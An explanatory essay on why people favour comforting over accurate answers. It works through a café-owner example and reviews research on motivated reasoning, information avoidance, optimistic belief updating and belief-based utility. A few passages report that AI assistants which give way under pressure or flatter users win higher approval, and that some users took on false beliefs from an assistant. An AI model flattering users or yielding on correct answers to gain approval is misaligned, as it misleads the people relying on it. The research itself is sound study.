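# Trade-off blindness: why people underweight accuracy when it conflicts with comfort

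## What it means to underweight accuracy, and how it would show

Trade-off blindness is a pattern in which people say they want the truth but often choose, believe or give higher ratings to an answer that is pleasant or easy to accept, rather than one that is more likely to be right. The term is not established, but psychologists and economists have studied the pattern for decades under other names, including selective exposure, confirmation bias, motivated reasoning (in which what people want to be true affects what they conclude) and information avoidance (choosing not to learn something that one knows is available and free). More recently, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found the pattern among users of an AI assistant, who gave lower ratings for respect and satisfaction to the version that stuck best to correct answers under pressure than to versions that gave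 way more easily.

Such people may care too little about accuracy, but that does not follow from what they chose, as an invented case shows.

### Two answers for a café owner

A woman who plans to open a café has found premises and asks two acquaintances for advice. One reassures her that the street has plenty of customers for another café. This answer is 60% likely to be right, and it is nice to hear, so we can score its comfort at +2. The other tells her that the rent will ruin the business. This answer is 80% likely to be right, and its comfort is -1. Both answers could be right, so the percentages need not add up to 100. She has to decide which answer to act on.

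Accuracy here means how likely an answer is to be true or, if the answer is a quantity such as next year's takings, how close it is to the true figure. Comfort is whatever makes an answer pleasant or easy to receive, including reassurance, agreement, praise and sparing the listener effort. A one-line verdict, for example, is more comfortable than a spreadsheet. Perceived accuracy is how accurate the owner thinks an answer is. She never sees the 60% and 80% figures, so she has to rely on her own impression of how far to believe each adviser, which can be wrong.

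A simple formula puts the three together:

rating = a × perceived accuracy + c × comfort

The weight a is how much the owner cares about accuracy, and c is how much she cares about comfort. We set c to 1 and assume for now that she judges both answers correctly. If a is 10, the reassurance scores 10 × 0.6 + 2 = 8 and the warning scores 10 × 0.8 - 1 = 7, so she follows the reassurance. If a is 20, the scores are 14 and 15, so she heeds the warning. The warning is 20 percentage points ahead on accuracy and 3 points behind on comfort, so she switches when 0.2 × a passes 3, at a = 15.

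Now suppose a stays at 20 and only her perception changes. The advisers sound equally sure, and she thinks each answer is 70% likely to be right. The reassurance scores 16 and the warning 13, so she chooses the reassurance, although she values accuracy as much as before.

| Weight on accuracy (a) | Perceived accuracy, reassurance / warning | Rating of reassurance | Rating of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
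| 10 | 60% / 80% | 8 | 7 |
| 15 | 60% / 80% | 11 | 11 |
| 20 | 60% / 80% | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 70% / 70% | 16 | 13 |

Much less confusion would be enough to make her go by the reassurance. At a = 20, she goes by the warning only if its perceived lead is more than 15 points, and its true lead is 20. If the reassurance looks 66% likely to her instead of 60%, the perceived lead shrinks to 14 points.

The numbers are made up, and nobody adds up advice this way. Only the ratio of a to c matters, and a should depend on the stakes. Someone about to sign a ten-year lease has reason for a larger a than someone who only daydreams about opening a café. But the formula still shows the difficulty. An owner who sees the odds correctly but cares little about them makes the same choice as one who cares a great deal but cannot tell the answers apart.

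### Why a choice alone does not reveal the weight

Economists face this problem too, because they usually infer what people want from what they choose. In *Measuring Expectations*, Charles Manski (2004) objected that the same choices fit many combinations of wants and beliefs. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski considered six types of proposer, combining two motives (caring only about their own gain, or equally about both players' gains) with three beliefs about how readily responders accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those four are purely selfish. For example, a selfish proposer might think the chance of acceptance equals the share offered.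 Offering half would then earn half the money half the time, or 25% on average. Offering 40% would earn 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%, and offering 60% would also earn 24%. Half is therefore the best offer even for a proposer who doesn't care about fairness.

Manski's other example, about schooling, is closer to the café. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what more education will earn them, and a researcher assumes that they take it into account. The researcher may then conclude from their choices that they do not care about the returns to schooling, when they may care very much but hold different beliefs from the ones the researcher assumed. Anyone who sees the café owner choose reassurance and infers that she does not care about accuracy could be making the same mistake.

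Manski's remedy is to ask people for their probabilities and combine the replies with their choices. If the owner puts the two answers at 60% and 80% and still goes by the reassurance, her a is below 15 on these comfort scores. If she puts both at 70%, her choice provides no information about a, because comfort would decide it whatever the value of a.

*Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) splits up a rating in a similar way in its model of how people decide whether to share a news story. Each feature of the story, such as being false, being funny or suiting the reader's politics, counts in proportion to how much the reader cares about it. The model then multiplies each of these terms by 1 if the reader is currently paying attention to that feature, and by 0 if not. If a café owner isn't thinking about accuracy, the first term of the formula becomes 0, which leaves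 2 against -1 however large a is.

In the experiments that Pennycook and Rand review, some participants judged whether headlines were accurate and others said whether they would share them. The first group was often very good at telling true headlines from false ones, but truth made very little difference to what the second group was willing to share. When researchers fitted the model to data of this kind, the average participant's dislike of sharing falsehoods was at least as strong as their liking for politically congenial news. Participants had often just not considered accuracy, so anyone who looked only at what they shared would have misjudged how much they valued it. The size of the effect may not carry over to trusting an adviser, which is a different act from sharing a headline.

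The same experiments show a problem with Manski's remedy, which is that asking people how accurate they think something is can change the behaviour the question was meant to explain. Participants who rated the accuracy of a single headline at the start went on to share relatively less false news.

### Four explanations of the same choice

At least four explanations of the owner's choice fit the formula. Comfort may inflate perceived accuracy, so that the good news looks likelier to her than it is because she wants the café to work. Or she may see the gap in accuracy and still prefer the pleasant answer. She may also be unable to judge accuracy, since she can't tell from two confident sentences which adviser knows about commercial rents, whereas the difference in comfort is obvious. Researchers call this a difference in evaluability, the ease with which a person can tell good from bad on a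 given attribute. Finally, she may take agreement as evidence of accuracy, because she has studied the street for months and an adviser who independently reaches her view is, on reasonable assumptions, more likely to be competent.

The owner must have a low *a* relative to *c* only if she knowingly chooses comfort over accuracy. On the other accounts, *a* can be arbitrarily high. Urging her to care more about the truth does not help if she sees both answers at 70%, because a larger *a* adds the same amount to both ratings.

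The word "blindness" fits some of these accounts better than others. *Coping With Trade-Offs*, a 2000 chapter by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes the underlying disagreement. A reader of the psychological literature could conclude that people can't reason through trade-offs between values, because such trade-offs are hard to think about, stressful and socially awkward. An economist would say that people make trade-offs every time they walk down a supermarket aisle. Tetlock did not want to leave the choice between these views to taste. In the café owner's case, evidence could help decide, since the accounts differ on what she perceives and on what she would do if someone showed her the true odds.

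### Underweight compared with what?

People underweight accuracy when they give it less weight than they should, so identifying underweighting requires a standard for how much weight accuracy should get. Researchers use several standards, which can lead to different conclusions about the same person.

Lost money is the easiest loss to measure. If acting on a wrong answer would cost the owner $50,000, then 20 percentage points of accuracy are worth $10,000 on average. An owner who knows the odds and still chooses the reassurance is paying that much for three points of comfort. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reports an experiment in which Ganguly and Tasoff offered people tests for two herpes viruses. For one virus, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning their result. For the other, which most participants thought more serious, 16% did.

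Such figures show that some people pay for comfort, but not that doing so is a mistake. Golman and colleagues point out that the pleasure or pain people get from their beliefs is a legitimate part of their welfare. A person who spends $10 on peace of mind may have made a good purchase. A loss of money is better evidence of underweighting accuracy when the person did not know the comfort had a price, or would have refused to pay it.

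We can also judge underweighting by the person's own considered standard. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, distinguish the preferences that would explain someone's actions from the preferences that represent the person's actual interests. To identify those interests, they would give some weight to what people report about their own goals, and extra weight to the choices of people with real training or experience in the matter. At one company they discuss, two-thirds of the employees surveyed thought they were saving too little. A third of these undersavers planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did, so their saving still fell short by their own standard.

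Even a person's considered standard can depend on when they are asked for it. Beshears and colleagues illustrate this with a person who counts everything in the future at half its value. An investment costs 4 and pays back 6 one period later. Well in advance, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so the person values the investment at -2 + 3 = +1 and plans to make it. On the day, the cost is no longer halved, so the value becomes -4 + 3 = -1 and the person backs out.

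Unwelcome advice has the same structure, since it hurts now and helps later. The café owner may sincerely want a frank adviser in January and still reward the flatterer in March. We can't tell from her behaviour alone which preference is real, and Beshears and colleagues accept that deciding requires a further assumption about what is good for her. For most purposes the January view seems the better guide, because she forms it before a particular answer has hurt her.

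Later regret is an unreliable sign that someone underweighted accuracy. It lets the person judge the choice after seeing how things turned out, but one weakness is that the outcome depends partly on luck. The reassuring answer is right six times in ten, so most people who rely on it will never regret it, even though the other answer was the better bet. Some who heed the warning will see another café succeed on the same premises and regret their caution.

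The other weakness of regret as a sign is that people only regret mistakes they discover. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Approval was well below average where the transcripts showed users acting on Claude's advice against their own values, but above average where they showed users taking on false beliefs. The second result is more informative, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help identify the first group, which partly explains its low approval. People who have not noticed that they are wrong have nothing to regret, so a lack of regret is poor evidence that they gave accuracy enough weight.

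### Where accuracy can lose out

The owner received her two answers together and listened to both. In practice, people can put comfort ahead of accuracy before that point or after it.

People can underweight accuracy when they choose what to learn. The owner might leave the second adviser's email unopened and so never rate the warning at all. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, pooled decades of studies in which people could choose between information that supported their views and information that challenged them, typically from a list of titles or abstracts with half on each side. They found a moderate preference for supporting information, of 0.36 standard deviations. The preference reversed when the challenging information was useful for something people were trying to do. An owner who must defend her plan to a bank next week, for example,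 may well open the email. This reversal is evidence against a fixed aversion to bad news.

It can also happen when people weigh evidence they already have. Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Peysakhovich and Karmarkar in which participants named a price for a gamble on drawing a red ball from an urn of 100. They knew only the minimum and maximum number of red balls. They offered more when they learned that the minimum was higher than they had thought, but their offers did not change when they learned that the maximum was lower. The café owner would be doing the same if a report of heavy foot traffic raised her hopes but the rent figures did not lower them.

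Finally, people judge the source. The owner may decide that the second adviser is pessimistic or envious. Bias is especially hard to tell from good sense here because, as Golman and colleagues note, people who reason impeccably from different starting beliefs will also doubt the quality or impartiality of a source that contradicts them. People also judge agreeable sources more favorably. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which participants trusted flattering AI models more and rated them as less biased. These judgments also affect later questions. An owner who stopped trusting the second adviser over the rent will probably not ask that person about the lease, the staffing or the loan.

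## The view that wishes distort how evidence is weighed

The café owner who dismisses the second adviser as envious may be sincere. On one explanation, her hopes for the café have changed how likely each answer seems to her without her knowing it. Comfort then affects her rating twice, through the c term and by raising the perceived accuracy of the good news. A few points of perceived accuracy can be enough to change her choice.

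### Kunda's account

Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is the classic statement of this view. Early social psychologists had assumed that people believe things because they want to. Critics in the 1970s replied that they could explain every supposed example without appealing to wishes. Kunda thought the dispute had continued because few researchers had asked how a wish could affect reasoning, so she proposed a mechanism.

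When people reason, they may want to reach the right conclusion, whatever it is (an accuracy goal), or a particular conclusion (a directional goal). Often they have both goals. An accuracy goal leads them to use the methods they consider best, while a directional goal leads them to use the methods most likely to produce the answer they want.

People who want a conclusion still can't believe whatever they like. According to Kunda, they try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept it only if the case holds up. To build the case, they search memory for supporting facts and rules. Everything they find may be true, but they don't notice that the search covered only part of what they know, or that they could have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted that one. Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase she takes from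 Pyszczynski and Greenberg.

Much of her evidence concerns the limits on this process. In one experiment, mostly extraverted students who were led to think that introversion helps people succeed academically saw themselves as less extraverted than other students saw themselves, but still as extraverts. In another, men who expected to date a woman rated her no more likable than men who expected only a brief meeting. Several earlier studies had found that expecting to meet someone increased liking, but those studies had supplied rich descriptions, while these men knew little more than the woman's tastes in things like food and colors. Kunda suggests that the men had nothing from which to build a case for liking her more. If so, the café owner's hopes should distort her view of something vague, such as whether the neighborhood is "up and coming", much more than her view of the monthly rent.

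It would be natural to expect that people who also care about being right would be less biased. Kunda suspected that the opposite could happen. People who stand to lose more if a cherished belief is wrong may put more effort into justifying it, and effort is what a good justification takes. She noted that nobody had seriously tested this by 1990. (Later experiments that pay people for accuracy bear on it.)

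### How the case gets built

The bias can begin with the question a person asks. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people tend to ask "can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one, which is a much harder standard to meet. The café owner can therefore believe that the street will bring customers after one busy Saturday, yet dismiss the prospect of ruin because one figure in the rent calculation is doubtful.

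Kunda reviews two experiments that fit this description. Researchers gave students a test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Students told they had the deficiency rated the test as less accurate, and the deficiency as less serious, than those told they did not.

People also choose where to look for evidence. In *Protecting the Ego* (Castagnetti and Schmacker, 2021), participants chose among sources of feedback about their performance on an IQ test. They tended to pick sources that left them room to misread bad news in their own favor, and on average they were still overconfident after the feedback. People can search their memories just as selectively. In one experiment Kunda describes, students recalled incidents from their lives that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. Those led to admire introversion tended to recall introverted memories first, and recalled more of them. In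 a separate experiment, students led to admire introversion were also quicker to recall such memories.

On this view, wishes also affect how hard people check the evidence they find. The best-known study of this is by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979), and Guess and Coppock (2020) describe its design and results in detail. The experimenters picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford undergraduates. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighboring states, and the experimenters varied which method went with which finding. Students first saw only a study's result, then read about its method, the criticisms of it and the researchers' replies.

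On a scale from -8 to 8, supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 for how well its authors had conducted it, and the anti-deterrence study -1.6. Opponents gave them -2.1 and -0.3. Since each method appeared on both sides, the methods themselves can't explain the gap. The students also reported how each study had changed their attitude to the death penalty:

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
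| Pro-deterrence study, result only | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| Pro-deterrence study, with details and criticisms | +0.8 | -0.9 |
| Anti-deterrence study, result only | -0.7 | -0.9 |
| Anti-deterrence study, with details and criticisms | +0.7 | -0.8 |

When supporters and opponents of the death penalty saw only a study's results, both groups moved in the same direction. But once supporters had also seen criticisms of the anti-deterrence study, they reported that it had left them more in favor of the death penalty. Opponents likewise reported that the pro-deterrence study had left them more opposed. Kunda concluded that people refute unwelcome evidence when they can and believe it otherwise.

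Part of this held up better than the rest when Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online. They again found lopsided ratings of quality, with a gap of 3.2 points among supporters and 2.8 points in the opposite direction among opponents. But the bare results did not move the two groups closer together. Supporters who saw only the anti-deterrence result reported a change of +0.2, and opponents who saw only the pro-deterrence result reported a change of -0.4.

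The conclusion that mixed evidence drives people further apart has held up least well. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how much their views had changed, but Guess and Coppock report that no replication has found polarization when researchers measured opinions before and after. The original study also had no control group, since every student read evidence on both sides. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different mixes of evidence, supporters and opponents both moved toward whatever evidence they had read. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (Kuhn and Lao, 1996) had already found that actual polarization after mixed evidence is infrequent.

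People can call a piece of evidence shoddy and still let it change their minds a little. This matters for anyone who collects ratings, because a person might learn something from an unwelcome answer but give it a low score.

Wishes can also affect which evidence people remember. Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, gave participants an intelligence test and put them in groups of ten. Participants then learned whether they had scored above or below each of three randomly chosen members of their group. Some estimated their chance of being in the top half shortly afterwards, and others a month later. Good feedback still raised estimates after a month. Bad feedback lowered them at first, but the effect faded, and participants recalled bad feedback less well than good.

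Bauer (2024) found a similar bias with money. Participants chose between two investments, watched a series of gains and losses, and reported what they remembered either immediately or a week later. Those with rosier memories were too optimistic about their investments and reinvested too much. A café owner who judges the first month's takings fairly in April could remember them as much higher by June.

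### Wishes or earlier beliefs?

Most of these results have an explanation that does not involve wishes. Someone who already has good reason to think that the death penalty deters murder also has reason to suspect a study that found otherwise. Students generally believe that they are healthier than average, so a test that diagnoses a deficiency may strike them as unreliable, whether or not they mind having one. Kunda accepted that this objection applied to many of the studies she reviewed, including the one by Lord, Ross and Lepper. (How far it can make polarization itself reasonable is a question for the view that trusting agreement is sound inference.)

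To test whether wishes distort how people weigh evidence, researchers need to compare people who have the same beliefs but want different things. Kunda tried this with an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who drank little. Among men, who presumably had the same beliefs about caffeine as women, consumption made no difference. It also made no difference among women when the article described the risks as minor.

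Assigning the wish at random is an even better test. Klein and Kunda told participants they would play a history quiz with a certain man, either as his partner or as his opponent, and then showed them a sample round in which he got every question right. Future partners rated him better at history than future opponents did. The opponents accepted that he had done well, since they too rated him above average. But they thought luck played a bigger part in the game and the average student was better at it, both of which made his perfect score less impressive.

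The same design works where more is at stake. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995), pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both knew that they had identical material and that a judge had read it and decided on an award. Before negotiating, each wrote down what they thought was a fair settlement and predicted the judge's award, with a bonus for a close prediction. Half the pairs learned which of them was the plaintiff and which was the defendant before they read the case, and the rest learned afterwards.

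When participants knew their side first, plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than defendants' on average. When they learned it afterwards, the gap was about $7,000. Pairs who knew first failed to settle 28% of the time, compared with 6% for pairs who learned afterwards, and failing to settle cost both participants money.

The order in which participants learned things was random, so earlier beliefs can't explain the difference. Greed alone can't explain it either, because both groups wanted the money equally by the time they made their predictions. The groups differed in whether they already wanted a particular outcome while they read. This is good evidence for Kunda's idea that wishes work by shaping what people take in, and it suggests that the café owner should get advice before she becomes attached to the premises.

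The size of the effect is less certain. When Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory, pairs who knew their roles before reading the case were again less likely to settle, but the difference was substantially smaller.

### Counting good news for more than bad

Economists have tested for this distortion more precisely. They give people signals of known reliability, so they can calculate how much each signal should change a person's belief, and then check whether good and bad news change it equally.

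Suppose the owner starts out thinking that her café has a 50% chance of surviving its first two years, which is odds of 1 to 1. She then receives five good signals and five bad ones. Each good signal is twice as likely if the café will survive as if it will fail, and each bad signal is twice as likely if it will fail (a likelihood ratio of 2). Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, she should double the odds for each good signal and halve them for each bad one. The five doublings and five halvings cancel out, so if she weighs the evidence even-handedly, she finishes where she started, at 50%.

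Now suppose she gives bad signals half the weight they deserve. On the logarithmic scale, where each signal adds or subtracts a fixed amount, a good signal still adds one unit but a bad signal subtracts only half a unit. Five good signals and five bad ones leave her 5 - 2.5 = 2.5 units ahead. Her odds are 2 to the power 2.5, or about 5.7 to 1, a probability of 85%.

Each bad signal lowered her confidence, but by slightly too little, and these errors add up as she sees more evidence. After ten good and ten bad signals, she would be at 97%. She would need twice as many bad signals as good ones to stay at 50%. With five good and ten bad, for example, she would still put the chance of survival at 50%, while an even-handed person would put it at 3%.

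The discount of half is only an example. If she gave bad signals 80% of their proper weight, she would be at 67% after the first ten. If she gave both good and bad signals half their proper weight, she would stay at 50%, because underreacting equally to both favors neither side.

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, tested for this with two qualities people care about, intelligence and looks. Participants took an IQ test or had others rate their attractiveness, which gave each a rank from 1 to 10 within a group. Three times, they stated how likely they thought each rank was and then learned whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen group member. After good news, they revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. After bad news, their revisions were far less predictable and did not properly reflect the strength of the news. When the rank reflected no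 personal quality, good and bad news had the same effect.

Participants then stated how much they would pay to learn their true rank. Some of those who had received bad news were willing to pay not to find out. Eil and Rao also separated good news from news that confirmed what a participant already thought, and found that confirmation alone made no difference. This is evidence against the explanation based on earlier beliefs, at least in this setting.

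In *Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius, Niederle and colleagues, 2022), students took an IQ quiz and estimated their chance of having scored in the top half. They then received four signals about whether they had, each with a 75% chance of being right. They revised their estimates too little after all signals, especially bad ones. In the 2011 working version, they revised their beliefs about 35% as much as Bayes' rule required, and about 15% more after good signals than after bad ones. Both tendencies were much weaker when the signals were not about the students themselves.

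A 15% difference is much smaller than the one in the café example, and it would take many signals to move anyone from 50% to 85%. If wishes have large effects on everyday beliefs, uneven weighing of clear signals probably explains only part of those effects, and selective searching, checking and forgetting explain the rest.

### The dispute over the updating experiments

The most heavily disputed evidence comes from a different task, which Tali Sharot and colleagues introduced in 2011. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) describes the task. Participants estimate their own risk of something bad, such as cancer, and then see a figure that is lower (good news) or higher (bad news) than their estimate. When they estimate their risk again, they typically change their estimate more after good news than after bad.

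Punit Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that this pattern is a statistical artifact. Participants see the average risk for the population but estimate their own risk, and the two can differ for good reasons. A non-smoker might think that the average person has a 10% risk of a disease and that her own risk is half that, or 5%. She then learns that the average is 7%, which is good news. If she still thinks her risk is half the average, she should lower her estimate to 3.5%. But because the task compares 7% with her original 5%, it records the figure as bad news and counts her correct revision as a failure to accept it.

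Shah and colleagues also simulated people who followed Bayes' rule and had no wishes, and found the same asymmetry. In five experiments of their own, they found no optimistic updating once they compared participants' updates with what Bayes' rule required.

Sharot's side has answered several times. Garrett and Sharot (2014), in *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, had already accepted part of the point. They found that participants' earlier beliefs accounted for the asymmetry when they estimated risks for the whole population, but that it remained under different definitions of good news when they estimated their own risk. After the critique appeared, Garrett and Sharot (2017) ran three further tests in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. They found the asymmetry for pleasant events as well as unpleasant ones, showed that people were closer to Bayes' rule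 after good news than after bad, and argued that the critics' methods were flawed.

Researchers then turned to neutral events, which people neither hope for nor fear. If the asymmetry also appears for these events, optimism can't be its cause. Burton and colleagues reported in 2022 that it does, but *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) reports a failure to replicate that result. The two sides still disagree about how to score the task, so more data from the same task are unlikely to settle the dispute.

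The economists' experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter sets the reliability of the signals and can calculate the right answer. Their results are also mixed, but with some pattern. Barron (2021) tested whether the asymmetry appears when only money is at stake and did not find it. Thaler (2020) looked at good news more generally. He asked participants for a guess that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low, then gave them a message saying which it was, from a source that might not be truthful. Because participants considered both messages equally likely, which message they received should not have affected how much they trusted the source. On average, they rated good news 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7. So if people do trust good news more in that setting, the effect is probably not much more than one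 point.

The evidence of a bias is stronger for news about oneself. Earlier studies usually compared a task that people cared about, such as an IQ test, with a neutral one. But people start the two tasks with different beliefs and different degrees of certainty, which could make them respond differently to news even if they had no wishes about it. *Optimistic belief updating and ex post rationalization* explains this problem and avoids it by keeping the starting beliefs the same and varying only participants' emotional stake in the outcome. People still updated optimistically when their self-image was at stake. Kozakiewicz addressed the same problem by giving everyone the same IQ test. Some participants received real signals about their results, while others said what they would believe if they received them. The real signals produced a large asymmetry between responses to good and bad news.

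Timing may explain some of the failures to replicate. In one experiment in UniDistance's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence*, people updated optimistically about their own rank when they did not expect to learn the truth soon, but neutrally when they were about to learn it. A laboratory session that ends by revealing everyone's score could therefore remove the bias it is meant to measure.

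The claim that people discount bad news in general now looks too strong. There is reasonable support for the narrower claim that people tend to discount bad news about themselves, particularly when nothing will soon prove them wrong. The café owner's situation fits this description quite well, because the warning is partly a judgment on her business sense and the accounts that could confirm it are a year away.

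### What the owner would notice

If wishes distort how she weighs the evidence, she won't feel any conflict between accuracy and comfort, because she will think the reassuring answer is also the more accurate one. Asked for probabilities, as Manski recommends, she might say 75% for the reassurance and 65% for the warning, and she would be willing to bet on those numbers. She could also give reasons, many of them true.

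Telling her about the bias probably would not help much, since people see bias more readily in others than in themselves. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1998) tested this with the motorcycle case and found that a warning about self-serving bias did not bring the two sides' predictions closer together. Having participants write down the weaknesses in their own case before they negotiated worked much better. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who had not done so. This is what we would expect from Kunda's account, since the participants had already read the damaging testimony and the exercise made them search for it.

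The view also predicts that the owner would switch to the warning, with a = 20, if someone showed her beyond doubt that the reassurance was 60% likely to be right and the warning 80%, because she could no longer build a case for the reassurance. If she accepted those figures and followed the reassurance anyway, distorted judgment could not explain her choice.

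## The view that people pay for comfort with accuracy

Suppose the café owner accepts that the reassurance is 60% likely to be right and the warning 80%, and still follows the reassurance. Many economists would consider what she got in return, which is a year of looking forward to her opening instead of worrying about it. If that year is worth more to her than the accuracy she gave up, she made a good choice. In the formula, her a is low relative to her c, and nobody has shown that her a should be higher.

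### Why free information should never hurt

Standard economic theory leaves no room for this bargain. It treats information as useful only because it improves decisions, and it assumes that people can ignore whatever they can't use. Free information can therefore never make a lone decision-maker worse off. (It can hurt someone who is dealing with other people. Golman and colleagues give the example of a union leader who avoids polling the workers about management's first offer, so that management can't be sure how little they would accept.)

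Suppose the café will earn the owner $50,000 if the street has enough customers and lose her $50,000 if it does not, and the chance of enough customers is 60%. If she opens without finding out more, she gains 0.6 × $50,000 - 0.4 × $50,000, or $10,000, on average. With a free and perfectly reliable survey, she would open only after good news and gain 0.6 × $50,000, or $30,000, on average. The survey is therefore worth $20,000. If she has signed a lease and has to open either way, the survey is worth nothing, but it does her no harm.

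That changes once we allow for belief-based utility, the pleasure or pain a person gets from holding a belief, apart from any decision based on it. Suppose a year of being sure of success is worth $10,000 to the owner, and a year of being sure of failure is as bad as losing $10,000. A year of believing she has a 60% chance feels almost as good to her as being sure of success, and is worth $8,000. If she sees the survey, her year will be worth 0.6 × $10,000 - 0.4 × $10,000, or $2,000 on average, which is $6,000 less. Before she signs the lease, she should still want the survey, because it improves her decision by $20,000. After she signs, she should be willing to pay up to $6,000 not to see it.

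The result depends on how her feelings follow the odds. If they moved exactly in step, a 60% chance would feel worth $2,000, the same as the average of good and bad news, and the survey would not reduce her comfort on average. She avoids it because bad news would lower her spirits more than good news would raise them. Golman and colleagues note that this assumption predicts much more avoidance than researchers observe. In one experiment they describe, participants paid to learn something that could not have changed their decision. Falk and Zimmermann (2024), in *Attention and Dread*, likewise found that most people prefer to get news sooner, although this depended on the setting. Golman and colleagues report that in one of Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, people were more inclined to avoid learning whether they would receive electric shocks when they had a quiz game to distract them.

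### Indulging a belief when mistakes are cheap

In *Rational Ignorance versus Rational Irrationality*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2001) proposed that people consume irrationality as they would any other good. Its price is whatever they personally lose by being wrong, which is close to nothing in politics and religion. Economists already used the term "rational ignorance" for the idea that voters know little because learning takes effort and a single vote hardly ever matters. But people who know little ought to be unsure of themselves, and Caplan pointed out that political and religious beliefs tend to be both confident and systematically biased.

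If the café owner likes a tariff that would cost her $10,000 a year, and her vote has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election, voting for the tariff costs her a tenth of a cent on average. If following the reassurance about the café adds a one-in-five chance of losing $50,000, it costs her $10,000 on average, ten million times as much. On Caplan's account, we should expect her to believe what she likes about the tariff when she votes, but to try to be accurate when she decides about her lease.

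Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, doubt that political errors always have such small consequences for the people who make them, because people also use their convictions to show others, and themselves, what kind of person they are. They think it is harder to explain why most voters would err in the same direction, which they must do for their errors to affect policy. The small consequences for each voter do not explain this alone.

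### A little optimism

Caplan's model is best suited to large errors where mistakes have almost no consequences for the person making them. In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), Brunnermeier and Parker argue that a small error can be worth having even where mistakes have serious consequences. People in their model enjoy looking forward to good things, so optimism makes them happier now. But they also act on their optimistic beliefs, which leads to worse decisions, such as saving too little because they expect to be rich. In the model, people hold the beliefs that make them happiest on average over their whole lives, counting both the anticipation and what actually happens.

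These beliefs turn out to be optimistic because small mistakes are very cheap. Suppose the café would do best with twelve tables. A thirteenth loses the owner only a little, since it nearly pays for itself, while the twentieth is a serious waste. The pleasure of optimism has no such slow start. Say that every percentage point by which she overrates the café's chances is worth $100 to her in pleasant anticipation, and that the resulting decisions cost her $5 times the square of the error:

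| Overestimate (percentage points) | Pleasure | Cost of worse decisions | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $5 | $95 |
| 5 | $500 | $125 | $375 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| 15 | $1,500 | $1,125 | $375 |
| 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $0 |

She does best if she overestimates by 10 points. If mistakes cost five times as much, at $25 times the square of the error, she would do best to overestimate by 2 points. But perfect accuracy would never be best for her, because a small enough overestimate always brings pleasure worth more than the money it loses. Economists describe this as a first-order gain against a second-order loss.

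The argument works for decisions that she can adjust by degrees, such as the number of tables, but signing a lease is all or nothing. A little optimism may not change that decision and so cost her nothing, while slightly more could lead her to sign and cost her a great deal at once.

Brunnermeier and Parker use the model to explain why people overrate their own investments, save too little and buy lottery tickets even when they generally dislike risk. Someone without a ticket can't dream of winning, so people buy tickets partly to have that dream. They note that customers of German savings banks can give up a fifth of their monthly savings for a place in a lottery for €10,000.

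### Beliefs as assets

Bénabou and Tirole treat beliefs as assets that people invest in and draw returns from. Some of the returns are comfort, but others are practical, because confidence helps people persevere and persuade others. In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole describe, Schwardmann and van der Weele gave participants a difficult task and told some of them beforehand that they could later earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had scored well. These participants were 50% more overconfident about their results than the rest, and the people they had to convince rated them more highly. A café owner who has to persuade a bank to give her a loan might therefore do better if she believes her own forecast.

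People also have more reason to protect a belief when they have staked a lot on it. If the owner has put her savings into fitting out the premises, accepting that the street has too few customers would mean accepting that she will lose that money. Bénabou and Tirole see this pattern in a study by Cheng, Raina and Xiong of 400 mid-level managers who worked in mortgage securitization before the 2008 crash. These managers saw the bad loans up close, yet they were more likely than lawyers and other financial analysts to buy a first, second or larger house at the peak of the market, and slower to sell when prices fell. They earned less on their own property as a result, so they were evidently not hiding what they knew for profit.

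Bénabou and Tirole take strong emotion as a sign that someone is protecting a belief. A person who wanted only to make good decisions would welcome more data, or at worst ignore it, and would have no reason to get angry. They also find that intelligence offers little protection, since people who do well on tests of numeracy and reflection update better on neutral questions but often worse on questions that touch their ideology.

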